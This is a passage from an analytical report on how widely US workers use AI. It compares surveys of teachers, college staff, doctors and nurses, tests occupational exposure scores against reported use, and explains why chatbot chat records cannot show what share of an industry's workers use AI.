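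Allen doubts that AI use hidden from employers still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives in the Atlanta survey report so much use. That argument works when executives are asked only whether their firm uses AI, but less well when they estimate how many employees use it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed service firms and manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey about their AI use in August 2026. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of the service firms and 51% of the manufacturers had used AI in the previous six months, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier. Among firms that used AI, the median share of workers using it was 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing.

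In the Real-Time Population Survey, by contrast, 48% of manufacturing workers used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The results may differ partly because the New York survey covers one region and its median doesn't reflect a few large manufacturers where most of the staff might use AI. The Real-Time Population Survey's online panel could also contain too many desk workers. But Gallup, which recruits at random, still found that 41% of manufacturing workers used AI at all in fall 2025. That August, 18% used it frequently, more than twice the New York median, even though Gallup's figure includes workers at firms that don't use AI. Managers in manufacturing probably underestimate how many of their employees use it.

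FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the share that told the Census Bureau they used AI. The spending data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably more inclined than most businesses to buy new software. Spending records also leave out free chatbots, so they would miss a clerk who looks up answers with one on a personal phone.

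## Surveys of teachers, college staff and health workers

Gallup's AI use figure of 41% for health care covers surgeons, billing clerks and hospital cooks, and its 56% for K-12 education covers bus drivers as well as teachers. Surveys of a single profession give a better idea of who uses AI within an industry and what they use it for. But many rely on volunteer respondents, and their definitions of use vary, so their results often differ. Recent estimates for nurses range from 41% to 82%.

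### Teachers

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education projects, surveyed 2,232 public school teachers about using AI for nine kinds of work. They found that 60% used it, 32% at least weekly and 28% less often. Gallup drew the sample from the American Teacher Panel, which the research organization RAND recruits by random sampling.

Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) gives RAND's figure for the same spring as 53%. That figure covers only English, math and science teachers' use of AI to plan or teach lessons. A teacher who used AI only to reword messages to parents, as Joyce Hatzidakis did at first, might count as a user in Gallup's survey but not in RAND's.

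Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found a similar result with a different random panel. Of the 545 teachers surveyed in April and May 2026, 62% had used AI for some part of their work, with a margin of error of five points.

Other surveys found much higher figures. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). That figure may include use at home. TPT, an online marketplace for schools, polled 11,500 educators worldwide, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). The 80% includes the 22% of respondents who had tried AI only once or twice. Without them, the figure is 58%, close to Gallup's.

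The number of teachers using AI seems to have stopped growing. RAND found that about a quarter of English, math and science teachers used AI in the 2023–24 school year, so the share doubled the following year. But Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, puts use among K-12 educators "last year" at 59%, compared with Gallup's 60% in spring 2025. If both surveys had about 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about three points, so use could have risen slightly but not doubled again. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, also reports that educators' use held steady over the past year. Total use among all US employees rose from 46% in fall 2025 to 53% in August 2026, so schools' lead is probably shrinking.

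Teachers' opinions of AI may be one reason. In the Ipsos survey, 40% thought AI had a negative effect on K-12 education, 9% thought it had a positive one, and most of the rest thought the effect was mixed. Schools don't strongly encourage AI use either. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that 18% of teachers had received any formal guidance on using AI in their work, based on a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers in early 2026.

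### Teachers and other school staff

Gallup's 56% for K-12 education looks consistent with 60% for teachers until one considers who else works in schools. Teachers are only about half of the staff of US public schools. If 60% of them use AI, the share among everyone else would have to be:

(56 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 52%

That is above the national average of 46%, which is surprising for a group that includes classroom aides, bus drivers, custodians and cafeteria workers. Principals and office staff would raise the figure somewhat, though a school has few principals. RAND found that nearly 60% of principals used AI for their work in 2023–24, compared with only a quarter of teachers.

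Gallup's K-12 sample may also include too many teachers, since Gallup doesn't weight it by occupation. If other school staff use AI at the national rate for roles that can't be done remotely (32%), teachers would have to make up 86% of the K-12 respondents to produce an average of 56%. If teachers made up half, the average would be 46%, the same as for the whole workforce. The real figure for school staff is probably between 46% and 56%.

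### What teachers use AI for

Most of what teachers do with AI happens outside lessons. In the Ipsos survey, 53% of teachers used it on at least one day in an average school week for planning or administrative work, but only 23% did so during lessons. Among teachers who had used AI for their work, the most common tasks were:

| Task | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Study guides, quizzes or classroom materials | 69% |
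| Lesson or unit plans | 52% |
| Administrative tasks | 42% |
| Messages to parents, or reports | 41% |
| Learning plans for students at different levels | 40% |
| Grading or written feedback | 15% |

This helps explain why K-12 education ranks well above retail and health care in AI use even though teachers have to work in person. Part of a teacher's job is desk work, and teachers use AI mostly for that.

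Ipsos found that 53% use AI on at least one day a week, well above the 32% Gallup found for weekly use a year earlier. Some of the gap may be growth in regular use, which can continue after the number of users levels off. The surveys also asked different questions. Ipsos asked for a whole number of days in an average week, so a teacher who used AI every ten days might well have entered "1". Counting only those who use AI at least two days a week gives 31%, about the same as the share of education workers Makridis counted as frequent users in early 2026.

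Estimates of the time saved differ even more. The Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025) reports that teachers who use AI at least weekly save an average of 5.9 hours a week, or six weeks over a school year. In the Ipsos survey, only 8% of users saved more than five hours a week, and 43% saved less than an hour or nothing. The average user saved about 1.8 hours a week if we take the midpoint of each range Ipsos offered and assume seven hours for the top group.

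The two averages cover different teachers, because Walton's leaves out occasional users. Even if occasional users saved no time, the average for all users in the Gallup survey would be 5.9 × 32/60, or about 3.1 hours. Gallup asked about each kind of task separately, so if it added up the hours, small overestimates on each task would add up too. Both figures are teachers' own guesses, but the smaller one seems more believable as a typical saving, since few of the listed tasks take a teacher many hours every week.

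RAND found that almost 40% of English and science teachers used AI in 2023–24, compared with about 20% of math and elementary teachers, and that use was lower in high-poverty schools. Chatbots were much worse at math then, so the gap between subjects may have narrowed since. Fortune (2025) reports heavier use among high school and early-career teachers in Gallup's 2025 survey.

More recent evidence on poverty concerns schools' support for AI rather than how many teachers use it. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) uses a survey that 1,254 principals answered between December 2025 and February 2026. The paper scores each school on its AI policies, training, tools and other signs that it had built AI into its work. Schools that were one standard deviation more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower, a small difference. District size accounted for about a third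 of the difference, perhaps because a large district can write one policy and run one training program for many schools.

Campos and Singleton also report that teachers were using AI in 90% of schools by June 2025, up from 6% three years earlier. This is a share of schools, much as the Census Bureau reports a share of firms, and it includes schools where only a few teachers use AI. It is therefore compatible with almost any share of teachers using AI. For example, in a school with 30 teachers who each have an independent 10% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

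### College faculty and staff

EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, found that 94% of college employees had used AI for work in the previous six months, according to The EDU Ledger's *Higher Ed Staff Embrace AI for Daily Work Despite Policy Gaps*. This is the highest figure for any group of workers in education. It is 31 points above Gallup's 63% for colleges and universities, although the surveys took place within weeks of each other.

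The difference in the surveys' questions explains little of the 31-point gap. EDUCAUSE counts anyone who used AI once in six months, while Gallup counts only people who use it at least a few times a year. But only about 5% of all workers told Gallup that they used AI once a year or less. If colleges are like other workplaces, counting those workers as users would narrow the gap by about five points.

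The rest probably comes from who answered. EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* draws on 1,960 responses from September and October 2025. EDUCAUSE worked with associations for institutional researchers, business officers and human resources staff, and presumably reached many of their members. The questionnaire, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, lists teaching as one of 21 areas of work, along with IT, cybersecurity, learning analytics and facilities. A groundskeeper is much less likely than an IT manager to receive such a survey, or to fill it in. People who already use AI also have more reason to answer questions about it.

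EDUCAUSE also reports that more than 70% of respondents use AI daily or weekly. It lists Zoom, a video company that sells AI tools to colleges, as a supporter of the research. In Gallup's August 2026 data, daily use at colleges was 17% or less. EDUCAUSE's figures are best read as describing administrators and technical staff interested in AI.

Professors seem more reluctant. AAC&U and Elon University's *The AI Challenge* (2026) reports a survey of faculty conducted from October 29 to November 26, 2025, almost the same weeks as Gallup's. Of those surveyed, 68% said their school was not very or not at all prepared to use generative AI to get faculty ready for effective teaching and mentoring. According to the accompanying report, 95% expected the tools to increase students' overreliance on AI, and 90% worried about critical thinking.

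The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* reports that 77% of faculty use AI to help them teach, but the survey covers 35 countries. The survey report, Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), shows that confidence is falling in the United States and Canada, where results differ sharply from those elsewhere. So the American share could well be lower than 77%. Reluctance among professors would also help explain why colleges match finance in total use but are far behind in daily use.

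### Doctors

Doctors use AI much more than health care workers as a whole. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The association asked which of 17 uses of AI were currently part of their practice, and 72% chose at least one.

The American Medical Association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% of doctors who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. Its report describes the total as "any awareness or use", but its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that 81% of physicians use AI. The release also calls this more than double the 2023 figure of 38%, but the 2023 survey had no "uncertain" option. The share of doctors who named at least one use rose from 38% to 72%, which is slightly less than double.

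Even the 72% may be a little high. Participation was voluntary, and only 1,342 of the 1,692 participants answered the question. If none of the other 350 used AI, the share would be 57%. That is an extreme assumption, but doctors with no interest in AI were probably more likely to skip the question or quit the survey.

Doctors, like teachers, use AI mostly for reading and writing. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which 39% of doctors did, up from 13% in 2024. Thirty percent used AI for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts and visit notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The survey doesn't measure how often doctors use AI, so a doctor who translates a leaflet with it once a month counts the same as one who has it draft every visit note.

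### Nurses

Surveys of nurses give such different figures for AI use that it is hard to choose one. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) reports that 44% of 2,240 US nurses surveyed use AI at work. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) reports that 65% of 1,136 US nurses had used generative AI for a work task in the past year.

Three surveys covered both professions. For *Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals*, Sezgin, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 524 American and British health workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports on a survey by the publisher Elsevier in 118 countries. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* comes from Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals.

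| Survey | What counts as use | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | At least one of 17 uses in one's practice | 72% | – |
| Incredible Health | AI at work | – | 44% |
| Carter | Generative AI for a work task in the past 12 months | – | 65% |
| Sezgin and colleagues | Any AI tool for work in the past 30 days | 85% | 71% |
| Elsevier, reported by TechTarget | AI tools for work | 57% | 41% |
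| Wolters Kluwer | Any use at work | 91% | 82% |

AI use was 9 to 16 points higher among doctors than among nurses in all three surveys that covered both. These surveys are better evidence of the gap than a comparison of separate surveys. Comparing the American Medical Association's 72% for doctors with the two American surveys of nurses would give a gap of either 7 or 28 points.

The doctors' lead may come largely from tools they find themselves. Sezgin and colleagues found that 60% of doctors used a personal account for work, compared with 31% of nurses, while access through employers' systems did not differ clearly between professions. Nurses may have fewer chances to use a chatbot during a shift, or worry more about breaking the rules.

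Carter's 65% probably overstates use among American nurses. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, and too many of them were managers or advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners. The odds ratios in the paper imply that about 53% of bedside nurses had used AI, compared with 71% of managers and 77% of advanced practice nurses. Weighting those two senior groups to their national shares lowers the overall figure only to about 63%, so if the estimate is much too high, the main reason must be that online panels attract people who like technology.

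Some nurses also gave inconsistent answers. Of the 394 who said they had not used generative AI for work in the past year, 40 said elsewhere that they used it for clinical tasks at least weekly. Carter points out that the frequency question set no time limit, but anyone who uses AI every week has used it in the past year. About one in ten of the apparent non-users must have misread a question or answered carelessly.

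Carter also found that nurses whose workplace had an AI policy had nearly twice the odds of using AI as those whose workplace had none. After adjustment for training, support from supervisors, role and other traits, their odds were 0.72 times those of the other nurses, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 1.07. The adjustment may go too far, since a policy could increase AI use partly by bringing training with it. Still, the result is another sign that the 27-point difference in AI use Makridis found between workers with and without a clear plan from their employer could shrink a great deal after similar adjustments.

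Incredible Health, a job marketplace for nurses, may define AI use more loosely than "at work" suggests. Among AI users, 37% used it for documentation and 23% for job searches, résumés or interview practice. Gallup's question about using AI "in your role" would presumably exclude job hunting.

### How 72% of doctors fits with 41% of the industry

Doctors have little effect on the industry's average because there are so few of them. A survey at two academic health systems, Stanford and Wake Forest/Advocate, shows this with real data. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, found between September 2024 and February 2025 that 24.9% of doctors used AI every day, compared with 8.1% of other staff. Doctors were 13.9% of respondents, so the average was:

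0.139 × 24.9 + 0.861 × 8.1 ≈ 10.4%

The published figure of 10.6% includes people who didn't give their job. Doctors were three times as likely as their colleagues to use AI daily, but they raised the average by only about two percentage points.

Doctors are an even smaller share of the national workforce. They make up about 5% of US health care workers, and registered nurses make up about 18%. The rate of AI use among everyone else in health care can be calculated from those shares and three survey results: the American Medical Association's 72% for doctors, Incredible Health's 44% for nurses and Gallup's 41% for the whole industry.

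| Group | Share of workforce | Share using AI | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Registered nurses | 18% | 44% | 7.9 |
| Everyone else | 77% | 38% | 29.5 |
| All health care | 100% | 41% | 41.0 |

Carter's figure of 65% for nurses would put the share among everyone else at 33%, the same as in retail. Either result is plausible for a group that ranges from hospital executives to home health aides. If every doctor started using AI, the industry's figure would rise by only 1.4 points, while a ten-point rise among the aides, technicians, clerks and cleaners would raise it by 7.7 points.

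Doctors probably make up less than 5% of the workers in Gallup's figure. Gallup leaves out the self-employed, and 23% of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey owned at least part of their practice.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Incredible Health's claim that nurses' use nearly tripled in a year, from 15% to 44%. In August 2025, Gallup found that 37% of health care workers used AI. If 15% of nurses and 72% of doctors did, about 40% of everyone else in the industry would have had to use it too. Managers and billing staff may well use AI more than nurses, but it is hard to believe that the rest of the industry, including aides and cleaners, was more than twice as likely as nurses to use it. Nurses' use has probably grown quickly, but from a higher starting point than 15%.

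## What task measures and chat records add

Doctors and teachers use AI mostly for reading, writing and planning, so an industry's AI use might be predictable from its workers' tasks. Researchers have tried this for occupations, using exposure scores, which predict how much of a job AI could do or assist. The scores get the broad pattern right but are badly wrong for some common jobs, such as receptionist.

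### How an exposure score works

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues built one widely used set of scores for *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). Sam Manning, whom the Associated Press interviewed, co-wrote the paper. The method has three steps:

1. Take an occupation's list of tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor.
2. Rate whether a language model with the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. The answer can be yes with the model alone, yes with extra software built around it, or no.
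3. Count these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and average them across the occupation's tasks.

The next table uses invented tasks and ratings to score an information security analyst at a technology company and a medical secretary at a clinic. Real task lists are much longer.

| Occupation | Task | Could AI double productivity? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Writing security guidelines for staff | Yes, alone | 1 |
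| Security analyst | Searching network records for signs of a break-in | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 |
| Security analyst | Testing systems for weaknesses | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 |
| Security analyst | Replacing a faulty device | No | 0 |
| Medical secretary | Writing letters to patients | Yes, alone | 1 |
| Medical secretary | Booking appointments | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 |
| Medical secretary | Filling in insurance forms | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 |
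| Medical secretary | Updating patients' records | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 |

The analyst's score is 2/4, or 50%, and the secretary's is 2.5/4, or about 63%. The real scores in Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) are similar, at 54% for information security analysts and 62% for medical secretaries.

Bick and colleagues found that 85% of security analysts used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 17% of medical secretaries, even though medical secretaries have slightly higher exposure scores. These scores reflect judgments about what AI could help with and don't measure whether anyone uses it.

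### How well the early scores predict use

Other researchers had scored occupations before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated how suitable each job was for machine learning. Webb (2020) measured how much job tasks overlapped with patented inventions, and Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) compared the abilities each job requires with what AI systems could do.

Bick and colleagues compared all these scores with the share of workers in each occupation who used generative AI between August 2025 and May 2026. A score explains 100% of the variation if it predicts every occupation's rate perfectly, and none if it does no better than guessing the average rate for every occupation.

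| Score | Variation in use across occupations explained |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, model alone | 5% |
| Webb | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, extra software counted as 0.5 | 40% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, extra software counted as 1 | 50% |
| Felten and colleagues | 53% |

Across occupations, the paper reports 5% to 53%, a range that excludes the 2018 score. Across tasks, the three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score explain between 7% and 44% of the variation.

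The version that assumes a model working alone does much worse than the others, which makes sense now that chatbots come with search, file handling and other tools that GPT-4 lacked at first. The ratings also depend on which model produces them. Bick and colleagues used the original GPT-4 ratings, but they cite Yin and colleagues (2026), who show that newer models give notably different scores. A low score from 2023 is therefore weak evidence that today's AI can't help with a job.

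Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 users of its Claude models what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People in occupations with higher exposure scores gave higher answers. Nearly six in ten respondents expected the share to be larger in a year, but the expected increase was about the same in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. If they are right, AI will become able to do more in every occupation, but the differences between occupations won't shrink. Claude users are not typical of workers, though, and the few in low-scoring jobs are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

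### Asking workers about their tasks

Bick and colleagues' August 2026 paper uses workers' reports instead of predictions. Since August 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey has asked workers their occupation and shown them its ten most important tasks, according to O*NET. Workers mark the tasks they do, and those who use generative AI for their jobs then mark the tasks they regularly use it for. A task's rate of AI use is the share of workers doing that task who regularly use generative AI for it.

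Bick and colleagues have collected answers from nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds of the survey. Workers marked an average of 4.7 tasks. The ten-task limit means the survey misses some AI use. Someone who uses a chatbot only for emails would count as a user in their occupation, but perhaps not for any of the tasks on their list.

AI use was highest for tasks such as reading documents for technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analyzing data for trends (58%). Nobody reported using it to drive a truck to a work site or collect specimens from patients. The lowest-use occupations, including fast food workers (11%) and people who stock shelves and fill orders (15%), involve mostly physical or face-to-face work.

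The largest errors in the exposure scores follow a partly different pattern. The predictions below come from the version of Eloundou and colleagues' score that gives a weight of 1 to tasks exposed only with extra software.

| Occupation | Actual use | Predicted use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% | −46 points |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% | −44 points |
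| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% | −34 points |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% | −31 points |
| Information security analysts | 85% | 57% | +28 points |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% | +32 points |
| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% | +41 points |

Clerical workers use AI much less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest several reasons, including weaker technology skills, little incentive to try AI, standardized procedures, and rules about confidential data. They also suggest that workers who use AI more than predicted tend to have more autonomy. That seems right for chief executives, 80% of whom use AI against a predicted 52%. It is less convincing for laundry workers, who also exceed their predicted rate (49% against 21%). The survey had no questions about autonomy or the suggested barriers, so these explanations are still guesses.

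Small samples probably explain some of the errors. The paper includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents. If only 20 construction equipment operators responded, the margin of error on their 61% would be about 21 points. The largest errors in a long list are also the most likely to be partly due to chance. The online panel may also have too many desk workers, which would inflate the construction figure.

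The clerical results are harder to dismiss. With 20 respondents, the margin of error on the medical secretaries' 17% would be about 16 points, so their use would still be far below the predicted 61%. Several clerical occupations show the same pattern, and Makridis found low AI use among office and administrative workers in Gallup's data.

These figures also cast doubt on the estimate, based on Gallup's health care figure, that about 38% of the industry's workers other than doctors and registered nurses use AI. In Bick and colleagues' data, only 17% of medical secretaries and 10% of licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, use generative AI. Managers, therapists and technicians would have to use it much more for the average to reach 38%. Gallup's broader definition of AI may explain part of the difference, or its health care sample may include too many people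 with desk jobs.

### People who do the same task

AI use varies widely even among people who do the same task. Bick and colleagues describe AI use as widespread but shallow. For more than 40% of tasks, over 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it. That share is above 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it never exceeds 70%. It is highest for reading technical documents, but almost four in ten people who do that task don't use AI for it.

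The task someone is doing explains only about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding their age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Accounting for differences between individuals in how much they use AI across all their tasks raises it to 44%.

Part of that jump is automatic because more than half of workers don't use generative AI for their jobs at all, so they count as non-users for every task they do. The 44% therefore mostly reflects differences in whether people use AI, but it doesn't show the reason for those differences, which could be workers' attitudes to technology, their managers' attitudes, or whether their employers pay for a tool.

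Bick and colleagues think one reason is that people who learn to use AI for one task find it easier to use for others. Current users who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks on average than those who hadn't, though the early users may just be more enthusiastic about it.

To get around this problem, the paper predicts each worker's AI use on their other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. Ten points more use on other tasks goes with five to seven points more use on the task in question. This comparison would still mislead if keen AI users tend to choose jobs full of tasks that suit AI. Comparing only people in the same detailed occupation would reduce that problem, but the estimate then falls to about one point, with a margin of error of nearly seven. Too little variation remains within occupations to tell whether learning spreads from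 task to task.

### What this means for the gaps between industries

It would be easy to conclude that tasks matter little for the gaps between industries, since a worker's occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in individual use and exposure scores explain only about 8%. But large gaps between groups can coexist with small percentages like these. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 70% of information workers and 32% of retail workers used generative AI in November 2025. In a group with equal numbers of each, average use would be 51%, and the share of individual variation explained by industry would be:

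0.19² / (0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 14%

A gap of 38 points explains only 14% of the variation between individuals because both industries contain many users and many non-users. Individual differences largely cancel out in industry averages, which cover thousands of workers, but differences in tasks remain if one industry has far more desk work than another.

An industry's mix of jobs affects its average AI use. About 80% of personal financial advisors use generative AI, compared with 18% of bank tellers, although both groups work in finance. If a bank replaced 10% of its staff, all tellers, with advisors, its AI use would rise by 0.10 × (80 − 18), or about six percentage points, even if the rate of use in each job stayed the same.

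Exposure scores would still understate some of the gaps. Four very different occupations, including medical secretaries and operations research analysts, share a predicted rate of 61%, which is probably the highest the score can predict. Even an industry made up entirely of such jobs would have a predicted rate below the 68% of information workers who used generative AI in early 2026. The scores also overpredict use in clerical jobs, so industries with many clerks, such as health care and government, would look closer to technology than they are.

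Actual rates of AI use by occupation are a better tool. Multiplying each rate by the number of people an industry employs in that occupation, then adding the results, would give the AI use expected if, for example, the industry's accountants used AI as much as accountants elsewhere. Any difference between expected and actual use would have to come from something else, such as employers' support or the particular tasks the industry's workers do. Bick and colleagues have published these rates, though many rest on small samples.

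If learning spreads from task to task, a small difference between industries could grow. A programmer who starts using AI for code may go on to use it for reports and scheduling, while a store clerk with no obvious first use for it may never start.

### How AI companies assign chats to tasks

AI companies can study use without relying on people's memories, because they have records of the chats. They still need to work out what kind of work each chat involves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all use AI models to match chats to tasks in O*NET, but in different ways:

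- OpenAI classifies one message at a time, using earlier messages as context, and assigns it to one of 332 activities.
- Anthropic classifies a whole conversation and assigns it to one of O*NET's more specific task descriptions.
- Microsoft classifies a whole conversation with its Copilot assistant and can split it equally between several activities.

Bick and colleagues sorted the three companies' data and their own survey data into the same 332 activities. They used OpenAI data released in February 2026, Anthropic data from March 2025 and Microsoft data from 2025. The table shows the activity with the largest share of AI use in each source.

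| Activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Editing written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |

The correlation between two companies' shares is 0.38 for OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.26 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and 0.08 for Anthropic and Microsoft. The survey's correlations with the three companies' shares range from 0.10 to 0.34. A correlation of 1 would mean the shares rise and fall together perfectly.

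These low figures exaggerate the disagreement, because a few activities with very large shares strongly affect an ordinary correlation. Rank correlations between the companies are higher, between 0.62 and 0.69. Grouping the activities into nine broad categories raises the correlation between OpenAI and Anthropic to 0.94, although Microsoft still differs from both.

Much of the disagreement between the chat data and the survey comes from how O*NET describes work. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O*NET lists include editing written materials. Many more people edit, but O*NET includes their editing in a larger task, such as preparing a legal document. A request to improve a paragraph usually doesn't show whether it came from a lawyer, a teacher or a store manager, so a model labels it "editing". The survey avoids this problem by starting with the worker's occupation.

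OpenAI has since studied what happens when the user's job is on record. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, analyzed more than 800,000 work messages from US users who had given their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. They sorted the messages into three groups:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Generic work, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Tasks from the user's own occupation | 21.8% |
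| Tasks from another occupation | 16.8% |

So only about one message in five would have matched the sender's own occupation. Among messages that matched a particular occupation, 43.5% matched the wrong one. The share was 77% for customer service staff and 75% for designers, who often asked for help with marketing or engineering.

Chin and Richmond interpret this as a sign that AI is widening people's jobs. They may be right, but they have no comparable record of what the same people did before AI. Some salespeople have presumably always written their own advertisements, even if O*NET doesn't list that among their tasks. The results are stronger evidence that researchers can't reliably infer someone's occupation from their chats. Inferring the industry is even harder, since an accountant might ask the same question at a bank, a hospital or a supermarket chain.

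### Why chats don't show what share of workers use AI

Even if a company knew every user's industry, chat records alone would not show what share of the industry's workers use AI. The number of messages from an industry depends on three things:

messages = workers × share who use AI × messages per user

Suppose two industries have 1,000 workers each. In the first, 100 people use AI and send 50 messages each. In the second, 500 people use it and send 10 each. Both produce 5,000 messages, although the second has five times as many users. Chat records also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI, so calculating the percentage of workers who use it would also require employment figures and a count of individual users.

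The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 52% of people who design computer systems or applications use AI for it, compared with 34% of those who direct an organization's operations. Anthropic's data has more than 80 times as many conversations about computer design as about directing operations. Coding may take more chats, and programmers may prefer Claude to other chatbots.

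Newer releases have more detail, but each still covers one company's customers. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, computer and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of survey respondents and a similar share of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. Managers are 23% of respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for other kinds of work, so this is another case where guessing people's jobs from their chats can be misleading.

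OpenAI's data probably have the opposite bias. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October with messages up to September, covers only accounts that people generally manage themselves. It excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The data could include Gene Walinski's questions about electrical supplies if his assistant is ChatGPT, but they would omit Andrea Tanzi's document work if Bank of America provides the tool. Microsoft had not updated its task data when Bick and colleagues finished their paper in August.

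Chat records are better at showing what people ask AI for and when. Anthropic found that work conversations in its chat and Cowork products most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A survey of how often people use AI would miss such spikes, which matter in accounting and other seasonal work.

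Use of Claude also seems to be spreading to more kinds of tasks. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in the three months to February 2026. But coding was also moving from the website to other Anthropic products, so some of the drop may only reflect programmers switching products. The drop doesn't show that AI use was catching up in industries such as retail.

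### Workers who might struggle to adapt

Manning and Aguirre use exposure scores to estimate how many people would find it hardest to recover if AI cost them their jobs. Their answer is 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workers in their data, which cover 356 occupations. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank occupations by exposure, using the version of the score that counts extra software as 0.5, and select the top quarter, weighted by employment. These occupations have scores of at least 46% and employ 37.1 million people.
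2. Measure four things for each occupation: workers' typical savings after subtracting debts such as credit card balances, how similar their skills are to those in other jobs, how many jobs there are per square mile where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. Homes, businesses and vehicles don't count as savings, and growing occupations count for more in the skills measure.
3. Put the four measures on a common scale, reverse the one for age, and average them with equal weights. Then rank the occupations by this average, which Manning and Aguirre call adaptive capacity.
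4. Count the workers in highly exposed occupations that are also in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

Of the 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as marketing management and web development. Highly exposed workers tend to have more savings and live in places with more jobs, so fewer of them are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity than the roughly 9.3 million there would be if exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated.

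The 6.1 million all work in ten occupations. Office clerks (2.5 million), general secretaries (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000) make up more than four-fifths of them. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the cutoff. Office clerks are at the 22nd percentile for adaptive capacity and medical secretaries at the 23rd, so a cutoff at the 20th percentile instead of the 25th would reduce the total to 2.3 million. A cutoff at the 30th would add receptionists and three smaller occupations, raising the total to 7.4 million.

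Manning and Aguirre published another version of the research as a book chapter, which covers 300 occupations and gives the number as 3.3 million. The order of magnitude and the concentration in clerical jobs are therefore more reliable than the exact figure. The savings data for some occupations also come from as few as 15 survey respondents, and occupation averages don't show large differences between people, such as a young secretary with no savings and an older one with plenty.

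Most people in some of these jobs don't use AI. Medical secretaries are among the most exposed workers in the economy, but only 17% of them use generative AI for their work. Secretaries who don't use AI could still lose their jobs if, for example, a clinic lets patients book appointments through an AI system. But high exposure doesn't mean that they will, and Manning and Aguirre stress that they aren't predicting how many people will lose their jobs.

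Some of these workers are also in industries where AI use is relatively high. Their share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where many clerks work for state governments or for universities, which are among the heavier users of AI.

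## What experiments show about the benefit in different industries

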